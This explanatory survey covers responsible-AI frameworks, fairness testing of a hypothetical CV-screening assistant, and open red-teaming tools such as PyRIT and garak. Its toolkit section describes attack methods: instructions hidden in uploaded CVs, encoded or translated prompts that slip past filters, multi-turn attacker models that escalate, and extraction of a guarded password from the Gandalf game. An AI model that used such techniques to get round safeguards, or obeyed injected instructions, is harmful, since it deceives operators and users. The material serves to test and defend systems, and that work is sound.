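# Responsible AI in industry: frameworks, red-teaming tools and fairness assessment for generative systems

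## What responsible AI, red-teaming and fairness assessment mean in a company

Responsible AI covers efforts to build and run AI systems that treat people fairly, keep them safe, respect their privacy and leave somebody answerable when things go wrong. A company that pursues it usually adopts a responsible AI framework, which is a set of principles, required steps and documents meant to govern how it builds and tests AI. Much of the testing is either red-teaming or fairness assessment. In red-teaming, people, software or both deliberately probe a system for harmful or insecure behaviour. In a fairness assessment, testers check whether a system treats people differently, or works less well for them, according to a protected attribute, which is a trait such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is a legal or ethical concern.

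Outsiders know about this work mostly from interviews with the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners and dates the start of serious corporate engagement to 2018. The studies cover fairness, transparency, privacy, security, accessibility and safety, and their number rose from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Over that time awareness grew and the work became more of a profession, though training and organisational backing remained patchy. The evidence is largely American, as about 130 of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia.

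### Who does what

The division of labour is easiest to see in a single product, such as an assistant for employers built by a hypothetical recruitment software company. The assistant runs on a large language model, a system that generates text in reply to a written prompt. The employer uploads a job description and the applicants' CVs. For each applicant, the assistant writes a summary of a few sentences and recommends an interview or a rejection. A recruiter sees both and decides whether to interview the applicant.

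The recruitment company pays for access to a model that another company trained, adds its own instructions, and connects the model to the store of CVs. Real products work this way too. *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation that the campaign group Privacy International published in July 2026, tested two products, including Talenteria, whose makers use OpenAI's technology for initial candidate screening. Privacy International could not establish whether Talenteria also had its own models. An applicant may therefore be unable to find out whose safety tests covered the software that read her CV.

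The split matters because the two companies know different things. The developer knows how it trained the model and may publish a system card, a document that reports its tests and the model's known limits, but it cannot know every job that customers will give the model. The recruitment company knows its use case, which is this model together with the population of prompts it will receive in this application, here CVs and job descriptions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single model that could serve equally as a creative-writing aid or as a summariser of patient records. The possible damage is far greater when it summarises patient records.

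In a large company, three groups share the work. A development team of engineers, designers and product managers builds and fixes the application. A responsible-AI office maintains the framework and helps decide what counts as harm. A red team looks for failures. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work there, the red team only identifies risks, product teams have the resources to fix them, and other teams run the standard safety benchmarks. The invented recruitment company is too small to have all these teams. Its responsible-AI office has two people, and it hires an outside red team for a few weeks before each major release. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, includes interviews with people at firms that test other companies' generative systems.

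Journalists, academics and campaign groups also test companies' systems without being hired to do so. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists developers, deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) and third-party evaluators as the audience for its draft guidance. First-party evaluation is testing by the developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else. By that definition, a hired red team is a third party even though the company pays it and controls what it may access, so a third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent.

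### From war games to chatbots

In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for their opponents (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units with the broader task of challenging the assumptions behind a plan before anyone acted on it.

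Computer security had adopted red-teaming by the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to attack classified systems as an intruder might. In the following decade, organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work. In penetration testing, specialists look for holes in a particular computer system, whereas a red team starts from the adversary and maps out what that adversary could exploit. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from the older security literature.

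Few AI researchers knew the term "red-teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that described AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and listed harmful or discriminatory outputs among those flaws. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the US government has since rescinded the order. Feffer and colleagues objected at the time that the definition was too vague to use in regulation because it didn't specify which risks to look for, who besides the developer should take part, or what should happen to the findings. They examined six exercises and found three kinds of teams: hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference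 visitors, and language models prompted or further trained to red-team themselves.

As red-teaming moved from the army to chatbots, its meaning widened in one respect and narrowed in another. It now covers failures that involve no intruder. One contractor in *Organization Matters* described the job as simulating hackers, while a risk manager in the same study compared it to content moderation on the internet. Majumdar and colleagues complain that what began as a way to question a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, has become a hunt for flaws in a finished model. A red team in the older sense would have asked whether the CV assistant should give employers a recommendation at all, but a red team today more often receives the assistant after it has been built and its release date set.

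Red-teaming in the modern sense covers both deliberate attacks and harm that arises in ordinary use. An applicant could hide instructions to the model in a CV, which makes the CV assistant a security problem. A recruiter with no bad intentions could also upload an ordinary CV and get back a demeaning summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues include both failures in red-teaming, and they judge that the same harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident than when an attacker has worked to extract it.

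Unlike red-teaming, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a common score, so anyone can run it on several models and rank them. However, its questions cover only harms that its writers already had in mind. Red-teaming takes far more human effort and its results are harder to compare, but a tester who sees something odd can investigate it.

Fixed prompts and red-teaming can give quite different impressions of one product. In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications with fixed prompts, then with red-teamers trying to break the applications' rules, and then with ordinary users in realistic settings. The harms were deliberately mild, such as television spoilers or a recipe with the wrong ingredients. NIST combined annotators' ratings of the conversations into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. A trip planner scored 0.72 on its five fixed prompts and 3.52 under red-teaming.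 A meal planner scored worse on fixed prompts (6.30) than under red-teaming (3.74), perhaps because the prompts were directly about allergies and raw meat. The annotators did not rate exactly the same points at every stage, so these comparisons are approximate, but a company that had run only the fixed prompts would have seen little risk in its trip planner.

In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking have become hard to tell apart. Much red-teaming software sends a stored set of prompts to a system and reports a percentage, much as a benchmark does, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the resulting confusion over what "red-teaming" covers. NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes red-teaming from its general evaluation advice, and even automated checks of whether a model refuses requests it should refuse.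 Another organisation might class those checks as benchmarks, so the name given to a test is a poor guide to what the testers did.

The terms for the parts of a test have more consistent definitions. The target is the model or complete application under test. A probe is a test input, or a family of them, written to bring out one kind of failure. The scorer is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether a response is a failure, and is also called an "evaluator", "detector" or "judge". The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that the scorer marks as failures of the target, so it depends on the scorer as much as on the target.

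### Harms of allocation, service quality and representation

Someone has to define what counts as harm before anyone can write a probe. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) sorts the harms described in 172 papers and frameworks into five types. One type concerns relations between people, and another concerns the effects of AI on society at large. The other three were in use before the review and have shaped industry standards, and fairness assessments rely heavily on them.

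A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a flat, from members of a disadvantaged group. The CV assistant would cause this harm if it recommended rejection more often for women than for equally qualified men. Shelby and colleagues trace the concept in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Barocas and Wallach now work at Microsoft Research and co-wrote the 2026 review of industry practice, which suggests how closely the research and the companies are connected.

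A harm of service quality occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. A familiar example is speech recognition that makes more errors with certain accents. The CV assistant would cause this harm if it garbled qualifications from foreign universities. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for practitioners, also includes extra labour under this heading, so an applicant who has to rewrite her CV three times before the software reads it properly has been harmed even if she gets the interview.

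Representational harms arise from how a system portrays people. They include stereotypes, demeaning associations and the absence of a group. Shelby and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that online advertisements with the word "arrest" appeared more often beside searches for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones. An assistant that describes a team leader as "supportive" when given a woman's name and "decisive" when given a man's would be another example.

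One sentence can cause all three kinds of harm, but at different times. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates what a system does in producing an output from the effects that follow in the world. Poor service often takes effect as soon as the output appears. With the CV assistant, an allocation harm occurs later, when a recruiter reads a lukewarm summary and moves on to the next candidate. Testers who look only at the assistant's text therefore see a possible cause of the harm and have to guess at its effects.

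### Why generated text is harder to test than a decision

Older fairness tools were developed around classifiers, programs that sort cases into a few categories. A lender's classifier, for example, approves or rejects loan applications. It normally gives the same answer for the same application, and the lender eventually learns which approved borrowers repaid. Testers can count the errors and calculate a fairness metric, a number that compares a system's outputs or errors across groups defined by a protected attribute. The CV assistant's recommendation is this kind of decision, but its summary is not.

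A CV summary has no single correct version to compare it with, since two honest recruiters would describe the same career differently. *GrandJury* (2025) argues that evaluation methods built on fixed right answers work poorly for this kind of output. Testers therefore often use a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute they mention, such as the same CV under two names. They can then compare the two resulting summaries with each other instead of with an ideal one.

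Changing the name on a CV to test for discrimination works only if the assistant treats identical CVs consistently. In early 2026 Privacy International created ten identical job listings and ten identical candidates, then had each candidate apply once. The match scores varied on both products tested, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. A tester who changes the name and sees a different recommendation may therefore mistake random variation for discrimination. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran every CV twice under the same name to measure how much the summaries varied before they measured the effect of a new name.

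Their study comes closest to the invented assistant. They had four 2024-generation models write nearly a million CV summaries, varying only the applicant's name. The factual sentences stayed largely stable. The sentence that judged the applicant's fit for the job shifted slightly with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases, and no group consistently came off worse. An audit that compared group averages could easily have missed these shifts.

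The result of a bias test also depends on which output the tester measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave 2,484 CVs different identities while keeping the work history, education and skills identical, and asked five models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model gave the men's versions higher salary estimates on average, by between 1 and 3 per cent. The job lists barely differed by gender. The recommendations used warmer and less forceful adjectives for women, but largely because the researchers had put such wording into the women's CVs. Differences by race were less consistent. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), which tested CV summaries, found almost no difference by gender but some by race in all models but one. These findings need not conflict, since salary estimates and summaries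 are different outputs. But a company's claim that it tested for bias is close to meaningless until the company says which output it tested.

Software cannot settle what makes a summary unfair, so people have to define it before they can count unfair summaries. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this task to measurement in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to define contested ideas before measuring them. Security testers mostly avoid this problem because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observe, a security hole can usually be reproduced, explained and graded for severity. But when a prompt produces a single harmful response, the team may not know why it happened or how often it would recur, and colleagues may disagree over whether it was harmful at all.

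Finally, nobody knows in advance everything that people will do with a generative system. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that developers deliberately make these systems open-ended, so testers lack a precise target. They cite a count, now three years old, in which fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Recruiters might start asking the CV assistant to draft rejection letters or choose whom to promote. They might also stop reading the summaries and follow the recommendation, and no test of the summaries would detect that.

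## How frameworks turn principles into required tests

Before anyone can test a principle such as fairness, someone has to turn it into a goal for a particular kind of system, and then into steps that a development team must take, one of which is a test. The test produces evidence for deciding whether to release the system. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the risk framework from NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 each cover part of this process. All three expect a company to test its systems but leave most of the test's design to the company.

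### Fairness in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

One of Microsoft's six AI principles is that "AI systems should treat all people fairly" (*Principles and approach*). The company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, splits each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, which Microsoft describes as steps that teams must take. The newest version published in full is version 2, which Microsoft (2022) released five months before ChatGPT appeared. The company has since rewritten the Standard.

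Version 2 has three fairness goals, which closely match the harms of service quality, allocation and representation. The quality-of-service goal is that a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups. The allocation goal is to minimise differences in outcomes between groups, and it covers systems whose outputs directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. The stereotyping goal is to minimise outputs that stereotype, demean or erase a group, and it covers any system that describes or depicts people.

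The fairness requirements grew out of work on speech recognition. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, a post about the new Standard, Microsoft (2022) explained that the Standard records the approach its staff had followed to improve their speech-to-text technology. They had learned to bring in experts early, partly to understand what else might make the software work better for some speakers than for others. The requirements suit this kind of system better than a chatbot because speech recognition has a right answer, the words the person spoke, so a team can count the errors for each group.

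If the recruitment company adopted the Standard for its CV assistant, all three goals would probably apply. The company could dispute the allocation goal by arguing that the assistant only advises a recruiter, who makes the decision, so its outputs do not "directly affect" who gets a job. A strict reviewer would reject that argument because the recruiter may just follow the recommendation, but the text of the Standard does not settle the matter.

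### The impact assessment and its reviewers

Work on the fairness goals starts with an impact assessment, a form the team completes early, typically while defining the product. In Microsoft's template, the team explains how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use. It then lists everyone with a stake in that use and the possible benefits and harms for each. An applicant, for example, might get a quicker reply but lose an interview because the assistant misread her CV. Microsoft's accompanying guide has sections on fairness, the complexity of the task and the role of humans.

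The team also records which demographic groups are most at risk, given the system's intended uses and the countries where people will use it. It has to consider groups defined by a single trait or a combination, such as older women. Microsoft recommends that teams talk to members of these groups and to specialists in the field, and points them to a guide on age, gender identity and ancestry in North America. However, the Standard has no fixed list of required groups, and the later steps all refer back to the groups in the assessment. If the recruitment company left disabled applicants off its list and no reviewer objected, it could complete every later step without testing how the system treats them.

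Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The Standard leaves the choice of reviewers to the compliance process in the team's part of Microsoft. The team must update the assessment and have it reviewed again at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, if the answers on the form show that a system is a "Sensitive Use", the team must also report it to the Office of Responsible AI, the department that wrote the Standard. A system currently qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A CV assistant would almost certainly meet the condition on life opportunities. Microsoft also lists "Restricted Uses", each with its own rules.

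All of these reviewers work for Microsoft. The Standard does not require outside review, although Microsoft hires outside testers for some products.

### The test and the pass mark

For the allocation goal, the team first checks whether its data sets include the groups it has identified, and collects more data if they do not. It then writes down which parts of the system it will evaluate, with which metrics and on which data. Next it sets the pass marks, called "Responsible Release Criteria". For each metric, the team must choose the largest absolute or relative difference it will accept between the rates at which groups receive the opportunity. The quality-of-service goal works similarly, but the team compares performance and can also set a minimum level that the system must reach for every group.

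The choice between an absolute and a relative difference can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the recruitment company tests the assistant on 1,000 men's CVs and 1,000 women's CVs with equivalent qualifications, and the assistant recommends interviews for 6 per cent of the men and 3 per cent of the women. The absolute difference is 3 percentage points, while the relative difference is 50 per cent because the women's rate is half the men's. The assistant would pass under a limit of 5 percentage points but fail under a relative limit of 20 per cent, and a team could set either limit and still follow the Standard.

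The Standard sets no minimum sample size either. The standard error of the gap measures how far chance typically moves the gap from one sample to the next. With 1,000 CVs in each group, it is about 0.9 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 CVs in each group, it is about 4 points, which is larger than the gap, so the test could easily show no difference or even an advantage for women.

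If the system misses its target, the team must reconsider its training data and design to narrow the gap. Microsoft concedes that this may appear to affect the system's performance and that the right trade-off is seldom clear, and tells the team to consult a lawyer about it. The team then documents any "justifiable factors" that account for the remaining difference, which in speech recognition could include background noise. Finally, it publishes the remaining differences and the reasons for them for customers.

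None of the fairness requirements forbids the release of a system that has missed its target. The goals on human oversight and on helping people understand a system's outputs are more explicit about shortfalls, requiring the team to work out a plan with its reviewers for managing the gap until it can close it. A similar rule applies when a system stops meeting fairness targets it once met. For some Sensitive Uses with extra quality requirements, the Office of Responsible AI examines the failed test and decides how to proceed. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for one of its intended uses, the team must remove that use from its customer materials, fix the problem or discontinue the system. A failed fairness test therefore usually leads to a discussion with reviewers, who can stop the release but don't have to.

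The stereotyping goal is the loosest of the three. The team must plan and carry out an evaluation, try to improve the design, document the results and inform customers, but it does not have to choose a metric or set a pass mark. Microsoft says that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than methods for the other two, which probably explains the omission. The company recommends red-teaming for stereotypes but does not require it. The assistant's recommendations would therefore need a numerical limit under the allocation goal, while its written summaries, which are harder to assess, could be released without one.

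### The rewritten Standard of 2026

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September, describes a new version of the Standard that more than 80 employees helped develop. A chapter for developers covers the AI that Microsoft builds, with separate requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build their own systems, and for finished applications. A new chapter for deployers covers other companies' applications that Microsoft uses itself or offers through its own sites and products. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as AI agents that carry out multistep tasks or chatbots that people might become emotionally attached to.

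The recruitment company would count as a deployer of the model it pays for. Under the new chapter, Microsoft's teams check the developer's documentation and then assess the risks of their own use. They record the risk that remains and their reasons for going ahead. The transparency report explains the structure of the Standard but does not include the wording of its requirements, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether teams must still set a maximum difference between groups.

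To submit a product for review, Microsoft employees now answer a few factual questions about it, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, along with more than 450 Sensitive Uses. Nearly 30 per cent of the Sensitive Uses were systems built for individual customers. Microsoft does not report alongside these totals how many launches reviewers delayed or rejected, so it is hard to tell from them how strict the reviews were.

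Its case studies show more clearly how test results affect a release. MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 generate pictures from written descriptions, and their developers identified violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. They tested the first model without safety filters, added filters, and tested it again on their own hostile prompts and on a public benchmark. They noticed that the model sometimes drew children when the user had only implied them, for instance by asking for people on a trampoline. They made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures.

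For MAI-Image-2, staff also examined more than 2,000 pictures by hand and rated the risk as low after finding what Microsoft calls "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. The case study gives neither the number nor the pass mark. It does not list stereotyping among the main risks, although the 2022 Standard has a goal specifically for systems that depict people. Microsoft has added benchmarks on the fair representation of people to its internal testing platform, so the team may have run them, but the case study reports no results.

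Companies can also use evidence to limit who receives a product or what it will do. Microsoft limited the May 2026 release of Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' health and medical records, to selected adults in the United States because its pre-release research had covered that group. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, refuses requests to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected attributes. Blocking a use may be safer than testing whether the system handles it fairly, but a company that sells a CV assistant can hardly block it from assessing applicants.

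### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, and published version 1.0 in 2023. The framework is more general than Microsoft's Standard, which contains instructions for Microsoft's own teams, because NIST wrote it for organisations of every kind.

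NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", the recruitment company would decide who is responsible for the assistant's risks and set its policies for managing them. Under "map", it would describe how recruiters use the assistant and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it would test for those harms. Under "manage", it would decide which problems to deal with first and what to do about them, including whether to go ahead with the product. Microsoft organises its programme under the same four headings and adds a central review before release.

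NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, but warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". In the "measure" subcategory on bias, NIST calls for an organisation to evaluate the fairness and bias issues it identifies under "map" and document the results. Another subcategory has nearly the same wording for security and resilience, which is where adversarial testing mainly belongs. Neither specifies a metric or an acceptable result, and the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. NIST is more specific than Microsoft's Standard about independence, since it calls for regular assessments to involve outside assessors or internal experts who did not work directly on the system.

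In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI. It covers 12 risks, including harmful bias, hateful content, false information that a model presents as fact, and weaknesses in information security. For each risk, it suggests actions under the four functions. These are more concrete than the parent framework and include red-teaming and comparing a system's performance across demographic groups. Each company decides which of the suggestions suit its product.

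The treatment of bias in these documents may change. According to the notice at the start of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, still treated the 2023 framework and the 2024 profile as current in May 2026. NIST's website still described a revised version as "in progress" in August 2026, and there has been no sign of a release since. The instruction does not mention bias testing, so NIST could keep the passages on it and delete only the references to diversity, or it could delete both.

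### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its work. Microsoft, which contributed to the standard, describes it as the first global standard of its kind for AI.

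A company can hire an outside body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate. The auditor checks whether the company has a procedure for assessing risks and effects on people, has put someone in charge, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. At the recruitment company, the auditor might ask to see the procedure for bias testing, the record of the latest test and proof that somebody acted on the result.

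The auditor would not normally feed CVs to the assistant. The company could keep its certificate even if the assistant treated men and women very differently, provided that the company had found the difference, recorded it and dealt with it under its own procedure. Certification can still help, because a company with no procedure may never discover the difference. But nobody can tell from the certificate how the assistant treats applicants.

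Company announcements can easily make certification of a management process look like testing and approval of the products themselves. Microsoft writes that it has achieved certification "across a broad set of AI systems", and names products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Health and Dragon Copilot. A hospital that buys Dragon Copilot learns from the certification that an auditor has approved the management process behind it. The hospital needs other evidence to find out the product's error rate and whether the errors affect some patients more than others. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is developing reliability labels that would draw on measured results.

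### What each framework leaves to the company

The table compares the three on five decisions that determine how demanding a fairness test is. The first column refers to the 2022 text of Microsoft's Standard.

| | Microsoft's Standard | NIST framework and profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Team chooses; for allocation, it must compare the rates for each group | Organisation chooses, with some suggestions in the profile | Organisation chooses |
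| Threshold | Team sets one for service quality and allocation; none for stereotyping | None | None for a model's behaviour |
| Sample size | None | None | None |
| Independent tester | Not required | Recommends outside assessors or internal experts who did not work directly on the system | Outside auditor checks the process for a certificate; no outside test of the model |
| Duty to publish | Must inform customers of remaining differences and risks | None | No duty to publish test results |

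Microsoft's Standard is the most specific of the three. It is the only one that requires a team to write down a maximum difference between groups, and the only one that requires customers to be told when differences remain. But Microsoft requires only "information" about the differences, not the figures, so a short statement that the assistant may perform less well for some applicants might be enough. Because these are the company's own rules, customers also have no obvious way to enforce them.

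There are good reasons to let the team choose the test. An error rate makes sense for speech recognition but not for a CV summary. In security, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often read encoded text, so an attacker can use it to hide harmful instructions from a filter. A smaller model may be unable to decode the text, in which case testing it for that weakness would waste effort. They advise red teams to start with the harm a product could cause in use and work backwards to how it might happen. New risks also appear over time. A fixed list of tests from 2022 would have missed the risk of a model running a scam in a spoken conversation. Microsoft's red team devised its own test for this because the latest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots.

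A uniform test could also worsen an existing problem for practitioners. Deng and colleagues found in their review that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines, but that few of these fit a company's particular product or industry. A compulsory metric suited to loan decisions, for example, would also fit poorly with the work of a team that deals with text.

A weak test can satisfy the same wording as a good one. The recruitment company could test 50 men's CVs and 50 women's, all from graduates of local universities, and accept a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If it then recorded a pass, repeated the test once a year and published a sentence for customers, it would have formally completed the steps for the allocation goal but learned very little. For the summaries, it could compare only group averages and so miss the rare extreme cases that Nghiem and colleagues found.

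A good reviewer would send that plan back, but the Standard sets no minimum that the reviewer can cite, and the reviewer works for a company that wants to release the product. Microsoft reports that its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in tests where one AI system judges another, so a team may choose a popular measure in good faith and still draw the wrong conclusion. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of compliance with procedure.

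Differences between products justify letting a team choose its metric, and perhaps its threshold, but they don't justify a test too small to find anything. A framework could leave the metric to the team and still require the team to state the smallest difference its sample could detect, explain why it would accept a difference of that size, and publish the result beside the limit it set. Some bias-audit laws go further and prescribe the calculation.

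## What open red-teaming toolkits contain and how a test runs

A team that has to design its own test can usually start with free software that sends prompts to an AI system, judges the replies and counts the failures. Three widely used tools are PyRIT from Microsoft, garak from NVIDIA, and Promptfoo, from a start-up that OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026. The recruitment company could use any of them to put thousands of prompts through its CV assistant overnight, but how much it learned would depend mostly on choices it made before the run.

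### One test from start to finish

A test begins with an objective, a short statement of what the tester will try to make the target do. For the CV assistant, the objective could be to make it recommend an unqualified applicant because of an instruction hidden in her CV. In Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters*, a guide to setting up PyRIT, the objective and the attack technique are separate choices, so a tester can try several techniques for the same objective and see which work.

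The software then needs a probe, which may be a finished prompt from a stored data set or a template with the objective inserted. Before sending the prompt, the software can translate, paraphrase or encode it, or place the text in an image or a Word document. Testers can apply several of these changes to the same prompt. The request stays the same, so the test shows whether the target's safeguards still recognise it. Weaker models often can't read encoded prompts. This may be why an older model in an example from NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* failed on far fewer encodings than an early ChatGPT model did.

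A single-turn strategy sends each prompt in a separate conversation. A multi-turn strategy continues the conversation, usually with a second language model as the attacker. The attacking model uses the objective, the target's latest reply and the scorer's verdict on that reply to generate the next message. The exchange ends when the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches a set number of turns. Some multi-turn strategies start with harmless messages and escalate. Others pursue several lines of conversation at once and drop the unpromising ones.

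*PyRIT*, a 2024 paper by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues on Microsoft's red team, describes a multi-turn attack on Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password and becomes harder to trick over ten levels. The team used GPT-4o as the attacker and wrote a scorer that checked each reply for the password. The software extracted the passwords for the first four levels. The attacker had access to the whole conversation, while Gandalf processed each message without the earlier ones, an advantage the software would lack against many commercial assistants.

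The software reaches the target through a connection that handles the log-in, sends the text and returns the response. The target may be a bare model or a complete application. The recruitment company should test the complete assistant, because testing only the underlying model would miss the company's added instructions and the store of CVs. Microsoft's PyRIT also supports indirect attacks, in which it first places the text somewhere the model will later read. For the CV assistant, that would mean uploading a doctored CV and then requesting a summary in the normal way.

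The scorer returns a true-or-false verdict on the response, a grade on a scale, or a category of harm. Even in an automated run, a human can edit the attacker's next prompt or decide the final score, according to two members of Microsoft's red team interviewed in Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

PyRIT saves the whole exchange in a database, including each prompt before and after transformation. Without the original, someone reviewing an encoded prompt months later might not know what it asked for. The development team also needs the record to fix the problem. DefectDojo's *PyRIT* explains how to import results into DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws. Each attack becomes one entry that lists the strategy, the objective, the outcome, the number of turns and the scorer's verdict.

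The final report summarizes the test as a few percentages. In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, the target produced 20 outputs and the detector, or scorer, accepted 17 of them, so the failure rate was 15 per cent. Several detectors can check the same outputs, and each gets its own line in the report, so adding up the failures from every line could count one bad response several times.

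A 15 per cent failure rate can also come about in quite different ways. By default, garak sends each prompt five times. Suppose the twenty outputs came from four prompts. If one prompt caused all three failures, a single weak spot explains the result. If three prompts caused one failure each, most of the prompts can work for an attacker who keeps trying. To separate these cases, garak also calculates hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. For a prompt with n responses, of which c are failures of the target, the formula is

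hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A prompt that succeeds once in five attempts has a hit@1 of 20 per cent, a hit@2 of 40 per cent and a hit@5 of 100 per cent. garak then averages the figures over all prompts. In the example, hit@5 would be 25 per cent if one prompt caused all the failures and 75 per cent if three prompts did.

### How PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo arrange the parts

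PyRIT and garak divide a run into much the same parts but name them differently. The table draws on Microsoft's documentation and garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Name in PyRIT | Name in garak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing inputs | Objective | Prompts | Dataset | Probe |
| Transformation | Prompt | Altered prompt | Converter | Buff |
| Strategy | Prompt, plus earlier replies in a multi-turn test | Next message | Attack | Probe |
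| Connection | Message | Response | Target | Generator |
| Scoring | Response | Verdict | Scorer | Detector |
| Storage | Prompts, responses and verdicts | Searchable record | Memory | Report file and hit log |
| Summary | Verdicts | Success or failure rates | Scenario result | Evaluator |

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, developed from Microsoft's red team's internal scripts. Microsoft released it in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024), and by that autumn the red team had used it in more than 100 operations. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code. The current version is 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is still mainly a library whose parts programmers combine in scripts, but it now also includes a command-line scanner and a browser interface for people who would rather not write code.

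The scanner runs "scenarios", which are ready-made combinations of strategies, data sets and scorers. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Scenarios* listed ten, on subjects including malware, scams, leaks of confidential data and replies to users in a mental health crisis. PyRIT typically runs every selected strategy with every selected data set. One scenario is adaptive. It mostly picks the technique that has worked best so far, occasionally picks one at random, and by default stops after three techniques for each objective.

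Most scenarios also include a baseline, in which PyRIT sends each objective to the target undisguised. Comparing the other results with this baseline shows how much the disguises help the attack. If the target complies with 30 per cent of plain requests and 32 per cent of encoded ones, encoding has added almost nothing, and the team should work on the target's ordinary refusals first.

The default runs are very small. Most scenarios take at most four prompts from each data set. The "rapid response" scenario covers seven kinds of harm, including fairness, so it tests up to 28 objectives, four of them on fairness. If the target passes all four on one attempt each, it could still fail on up to 53 per cent of similar prompts, by the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. A sample report in Microsoft's guide shows an overall success rate of 0 per cent from two prompts. Two prompts are enough to illustrate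 the format, but a company that reported no failures from a default run would have shown little more than that the software worked.

Whereas PyRIT offers parts, garak is a scanner that works as soon as the user names a target. NVIDIA compares it to nmap, a program that security specialists use to scan networks. The current version, 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes and an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Garak runs all the active probes unless the user selects particular ones. According to its guide to a typical run, a component called the harness looks up each probe's detectors and applies them to the responses. The user therefore doesn't have to choose detectors, but whoever chose them knew nothing about the user's application.

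garak can group its results under headings from outside lists, including the ten main risks for language-model applications according to OWASP, a security non-profit, and the EU AI Act. A manager could easily mistake a row of passes under "EU AI Act" for evidence of legal compliance, when it only means that somebody has tagged those probes as relevant to the Act.

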